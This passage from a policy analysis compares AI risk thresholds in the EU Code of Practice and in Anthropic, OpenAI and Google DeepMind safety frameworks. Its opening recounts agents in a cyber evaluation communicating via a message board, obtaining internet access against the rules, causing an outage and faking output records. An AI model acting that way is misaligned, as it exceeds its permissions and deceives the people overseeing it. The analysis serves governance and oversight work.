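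The number of agents running at once is a closer measure of the hazard, but it is hard to define. One agent can launch others, and a developer could replace ten short runs with one long one. The long run might not be safer, because OpenAI found that agents with more computation for reasoning were more likely to join the message board. The cluster threshold in Biden's order would have measured a data centre's capacity to run many agents, but not how many were running or whether they could communicate.

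A better rule might count agents together only if they can affect one another, much as American chemical rules group tanks that a single accident could involve. But OpenAI thought its agents were isolated, so if it had applied such a rule in good faith, it would have counted each one separately and stayed below any threshold higher than one.

Counting permissions suits a concentrated hazard, such as a single agent that controls a bank's payments. In July it would have given a low figure, because OpenAI had not given the agents direct internet access and they obtained it by breaking the rules. The number of users, which Annex XIII of the AI Act treats as a sign of a model's reach, is the worst guide to this incident because only a small number of OpenAI staff used the research model.

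Ansari looks beyond thresholds and assesses 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. He judges that the technology needed for 15 of them is already in commercial use, but this judgment holds only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have low to medium capabilities. None of the 20 is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. His ratings are for models that large companies provide commercially, so they are less applicable to open-weight models on people's own computers.

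### Evaluation, monitoring and incident reporting

Critics of a new threshold can reply that OpenAI discovered the problem without one. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI removed their access and fixed the flaws it had found. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July, a day before the new message board appeared. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

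OpenAI also reports that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. In preliminary tests, agents given its commercial instructions and software were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym. OpenAI produced these findings itself after the incident, but they support monitoring agents rather than adding another count of them.

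Evaluation is a less straightforward answer because the attack happened during one. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' maximum capabilities. Such tests are still necessary, but they need containment strong enough for the abilities they are meant to detect.

Monitoring also depends on reliable records. METR found faked outputs in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 agent records it examined, although all the cases it found were small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scoring and monitoring systems ultimately receive.

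Incident reporting can help outsiders learn from failures, but the current rules fit this hazard poorly. TNW reports that the EU's code of practice gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Neither deadline clearly applies when thousands of agents misbehave without measurable harm, as happened on the German wiki. OpenAI did file a report on the wiki, but TNW could not establish which duty it was meant to satisfy. In Tech Policy Press, critics object that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents focuses on single agents and single events, and so overlooks harm that builds up through interactions.

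Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the attack shows a need for better information-sharing requirements. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations that include whether copies of a model colluded. Such investigations can be expensive. In METR's work at OpenAI, three researchers used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits in six days and still could not check much of the analysis by hand. OpenAI also chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report.

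These measures suit the hazard better than a new legal tier based on the number of agents. OpenAI was probably in the EU's upper tier already, and its main failures were in containment and its response to warnings. A count could still be useful as part of those duties. For example, a developer might have to test whether agents can communicate before it runs more than 1,000 of them at once. Such a test on 7 July might have missed the unknown flaw that later gave the agents internet access, but it could have checked whether they could still leave one another messages.

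## How AI safety assessments treat models below a trigger

A compute threshold determines which models a law covers. The developer then mostly assesses for itself how dangerous a covered model is and what precautions it needs. In the EU, developers can follow the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*, this chapter concerns only the few providers of models with systemic risk. Several companies also have their own frameworks, which call for extra safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability.

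### The full assessment in the EU Code

Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. A provider first writes a framework that explains how it will manage systemic risks. It then assesses each model in four steps before placing it on the market:

1. It identifies the risks. Four are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The provider looks for others too, and works out scenarios in which each could cause harm.
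2. It analyses each risk by gathering information, testing the model, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or just a word such as "moderate".
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable. To do this it normally defines tiers by what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached, and leaves a safety margin.
4. If the risks are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment before going ahead.

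Testers must draw out at least as much of the model's capability as likely misusers could, and must give it the kind of tools it will have in use. Independent evaluators normally have to test it too. By release, the provider sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report that justifies its decision and describes what would undermine that justification.

The provider must reassess the model if, for example, it gains new tools or uses much more computation to answer. Inference compute therefore matters once a model is covered, even though it does not count toward the threshold. The Code sets no common level of acceptable risk, so providers with equally capable models could set different limits.

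### Models judged similarly safe or safer

A covered model gets lighter treatment if its provider can show that it is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The reference model must have passed the full assessment or been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The provider must also know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reason to think the reference's risks are unacceptable.

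The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which it could cause harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference on short tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The provider may disregard a minor gain that does not materially increase the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reason to think it is.

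The provider applies these conditions separately to each risk. Suppose it compares a new model with one it has already assessed, and gets these invented scores:

| Test | Assessed model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 82 | 74 |
| Cyberattack skills | 55 | 41 |
| Weapons-related biology | 61 | 66 |

The new model can qualify with respect to cyberattack risk. It can qualify with respect to biological weapons risk only if the provider shows that the five extra points make no material difference. Otherwise, it still needs outside evaluators for that risk.

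Qualifying mainly reduces outside scrutiny. For that risk, the provider does not have to use independent evaluators before release or give them free access afterwards. It also does not have to publish a summary of a qualifying model's report, and if the model qualifies for every identified risk, it is exempt from the six-monthly updates required for leading models. The provider must still identify risks, run its own tests, maintain safeguards, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model qualifies.

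This is a sensible way to avoid repeating expensive work on a smaller version of an assessed model. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties and warned that the compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. The drawback is that the provider makes the comparison and then skips the checks most likely to reveal a mistake in that comparison.

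Small increases could also add up. If a provider releases five models in turn, each scoring two points higher than the last on a cyber test, it might dismiss each gain as minor even though the total is ten points. The conditions don't expressly stop the provider from using each model as the reference for the next, if each has completed the required assessment. Comparing every model with the original reference would prevent this.

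A separate rule exempts a model from the Code's security measures if it is less capable than an existing open-weight model. A thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But a model that is weaker in general may still be better at one dangerous task, and the rule gives no method for comparing the two models.

### Capability thresholds at three companies

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind in 2023 and that 11 others have followed. These frameworks start from capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do rather than on what went into making it.

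Anthropic nevertheless used to rely on a quantity to decide when to test. From October 2024, it required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated improvements to a model after its main training. Effective compute combines growth in computation with growth in efficiency, so a new model that used twice the computation and a training method twice as efficient represented a fourfold increase. This measure accounts for better algorithms, which a FLOP threshold ignores, but the developer must estimate how much better they are.

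The original 2023 policy also required a sixfold buffer, so that tests would show a model was still well short of a dangerous level. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its methods could not predict this buffer with confidence. Some tests had also omitted basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as picking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. Still, a weak test can place a model below a threshold, just as a wrong label can place fireworks in a milder class.

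The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no such multiple. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed. It covers its other public models in a Risk Report every three to six months.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open unprecedented routes. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of capability, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

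Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added lower Tracked Capability Levels in some fields. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger a proportionate assessment when a risk becomes significant but is still below the critical level.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts closer assessment | A significantly more capable model | Moving to the next stage of development or release | Reaching a Tracked or Critical level |
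| What a model below the thresholds receives | Coverage in regular Risk Reports, if public | Tests, but no graded level below High | Standard testing and some early safeguards |
| How the company handles uncertainty | A reasoned case instead of a fixed test | Precautions if it cannot rule out a level | Safeguards before a critical level |

The OpenAI column combines two documents. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the 2025 framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, structured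 arguments that a system is safe enough.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in opposite directions below their main thresholds. In 2025, OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels of its original framework. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* acknowledges the case for this, since every decent model was at least Medium by then and people accepted the release of Medium models. But it objects that the lower levels still helped people compare how dangerous models were. Google DeepMind's Tracked levels not only label a model but also lead to an assessment. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, as part of normal development.

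### When a company cannot rule out a threshold

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to have standard safeguards only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic therefore had to show that a model was safely below them, even if no test had put it above one. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company released the model with stronger safeguards under this rule because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make weapons.

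OpenAI took a similar approach with its Astra model in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not yet classified the model but paused any work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September. Waiting for that classification would have delayed the precautions by more than three weeks.

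This approach is harder to sustain if a company can rarely rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was becoming difficult to establish and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the safeguards chosen for the model but argued that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and might give the wrong answer for a later model.

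Anthropic rewrote its policy that month. A model crosses its current threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. For example, if computation and efficiency would each normally triple in a year, normal progress is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for 9 × 9 = 81-fold progress.

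The rewrite also separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, so crossing a threshold no longer commits Anthropic to meeting its own recommended standard. Anthropic argues that if one company pauses to add safeguards while less careful ones continue, the world may be less safe. GovAI accepts that admitting this is better than making promises a company will not keep, but says the benefit depends on how Anthropic implements the policy and how others respond.

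### Claude Mythos 5, between two weapons thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage, and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the world-leading specialist, one of a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

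CB-2 compares against a team that has only the AI models of 2023. Unlike the EU's test of matching "the most advanced models", this standard does not rise as other models improve.

In June 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 above CB-1 but below CB-2. In the model's card, which *Claude Fable 5* reposts, Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups that wanted to cause harm.

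For CB-1, Anthropic plans to use at least the protections it calls ASL-3. These include classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges), controls on who can use the model without classifiers, and security against theft. For CB-2, it would apply equal or stronger protections to a wider range of uses and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. A model just below the CB-2 threshold would therefore have most of the protections it would have just above it.

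The gap is larger in Anthropic's recommendations for the industry. At CB-1, they focus on individuals and relatively small teams. They don't call for protection that would stop well-resourced groups until CB-2, and Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could help such groups.

Outsiders checked this placement only in part. The card mentions testing by METR in support of a different conclusion. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence for the next version, which Anthropic also placed below CB-2. Anthropic had used both automated and human-run tests, and MCNAIR highlights Anthropic's dependence on the human-run ones, which are labor-intensive. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of, on designing RNA sequences, dated from May. Reviewing published results can expose weak reasoning but cannot show what a different test of the model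 would have found.

Anthropic's policy did not require an outside review either. It requires one only when a Risk Report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and omits important information, or when a trust that helps govern the company requests one. An uncertain judgement about biological weapons does not trigger a review. Under the EU Code, a provider would normally need independent evaluators for that risk unless it could show that the model was similarly safe.

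Claude Opus 5, released in July, received the same placement. Anthropic judged it no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable generally available model. But thezvi noted in *Claude Opus 5* that the model matched or beat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many tests while being weaker at cyberattacks and dangerous biology, partly because Anthropic had avoided relevant training. A developer can therefore reduce a specific danger without making a model less generally useful, and neither a compute total nor a general test score would show the reduction.

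### Several capabilities below their thresholds

Most thresholds apply to one kind of danger at a time, but an attack usually needs several skills. Suppose a cyberattack has four stages and a model succeeds at each half the time. If the stages are independent, it completes the attack about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). If its success rate at each stage rises to 80%, that figure rises to about 41% (0.8⁴). The chance of a complete attack would rise more than sixfold, even though separate tests of each skill would show only a moderate improvement.

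The EU Code partly accounts for combined risks by requiring providers to decide whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, as well as each risk separately. Providers must also consider whether one risk could set off another, and what might happen when sources of risk combine, such as hacking skill and the ability to work autonomously. But the Code gives no method for combining risks. A version of the Seveso sum of fractions would be hard to justify, because half of a biology threshold and half of a cyber threshold have no common unit. Testing complete tasks is more promising. Anthropic's CB-2 definition takes this approach by covering everything from designing a weapon to spreading it.

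OpenAI treats its categories more separately. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. On that reading, a model could be High in biology and just below High in cyber without triggering those safeguards. The same critic objects that the framework does not specify how much assurance its safeguards must provide.

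OpenAI may also overlook harm that builds up slowly. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company counts a capability as relevant only if it meets all five criteria, one of which is that the harm would be immediate or irreversible. Thousands of small frauds might do great damage without meeting that criterion, just as they might not meet the "single incident" wording in the state laws. It is reasonable to focus the framework on disasters that a company cannot fix after release, but other policies then have to deal with the frauds.

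### Families of models and their tools

Developers often assess a new model by comparing it with their other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports tests for weapons, automated research and misalignment, even though Anthropic concluded that the model did not surpass its most capable one. Anthropic also tested Claude Sonnet 5, which was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated research test. Sonnet 5's alignment risk was very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, so a developer can't assume that a model is safer because a more capable one has passed.

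Comparing related models is different from adding up their risks. Anthropic's policy allows it to analyse similar models together, but mainly to avoid repetition. Its Risk Reports must also assess overall risk, which can include what the models could do jointly, but the policy prescribes no test for this.

The EU Code counts the versions of one model together, including the most advanced, those with few safeguards and those in wide use. It lists access to other models and collusion with them as possible sources of risk. A provider may write one report for several models if it cannot explain the assessment of one without the others.

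Tools receive more attention because they affect how evaluators test a model and when its provider must reassess it. The similarly-safe rule is slightly weaker on tools, because its list of relevant differences includes abilities, behaviour and safeguards but not access to tools. A careful provider would still notice if a new tool created a new way to cause harm.

An assessment under these rules could identify the risk in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a capable agent and a weaker model with dangerous biological knowledge. If the agent is covered, its provider should consider what happens when it can consult the other model. The Code does not require anyone to assess the pair if neither model is covered.
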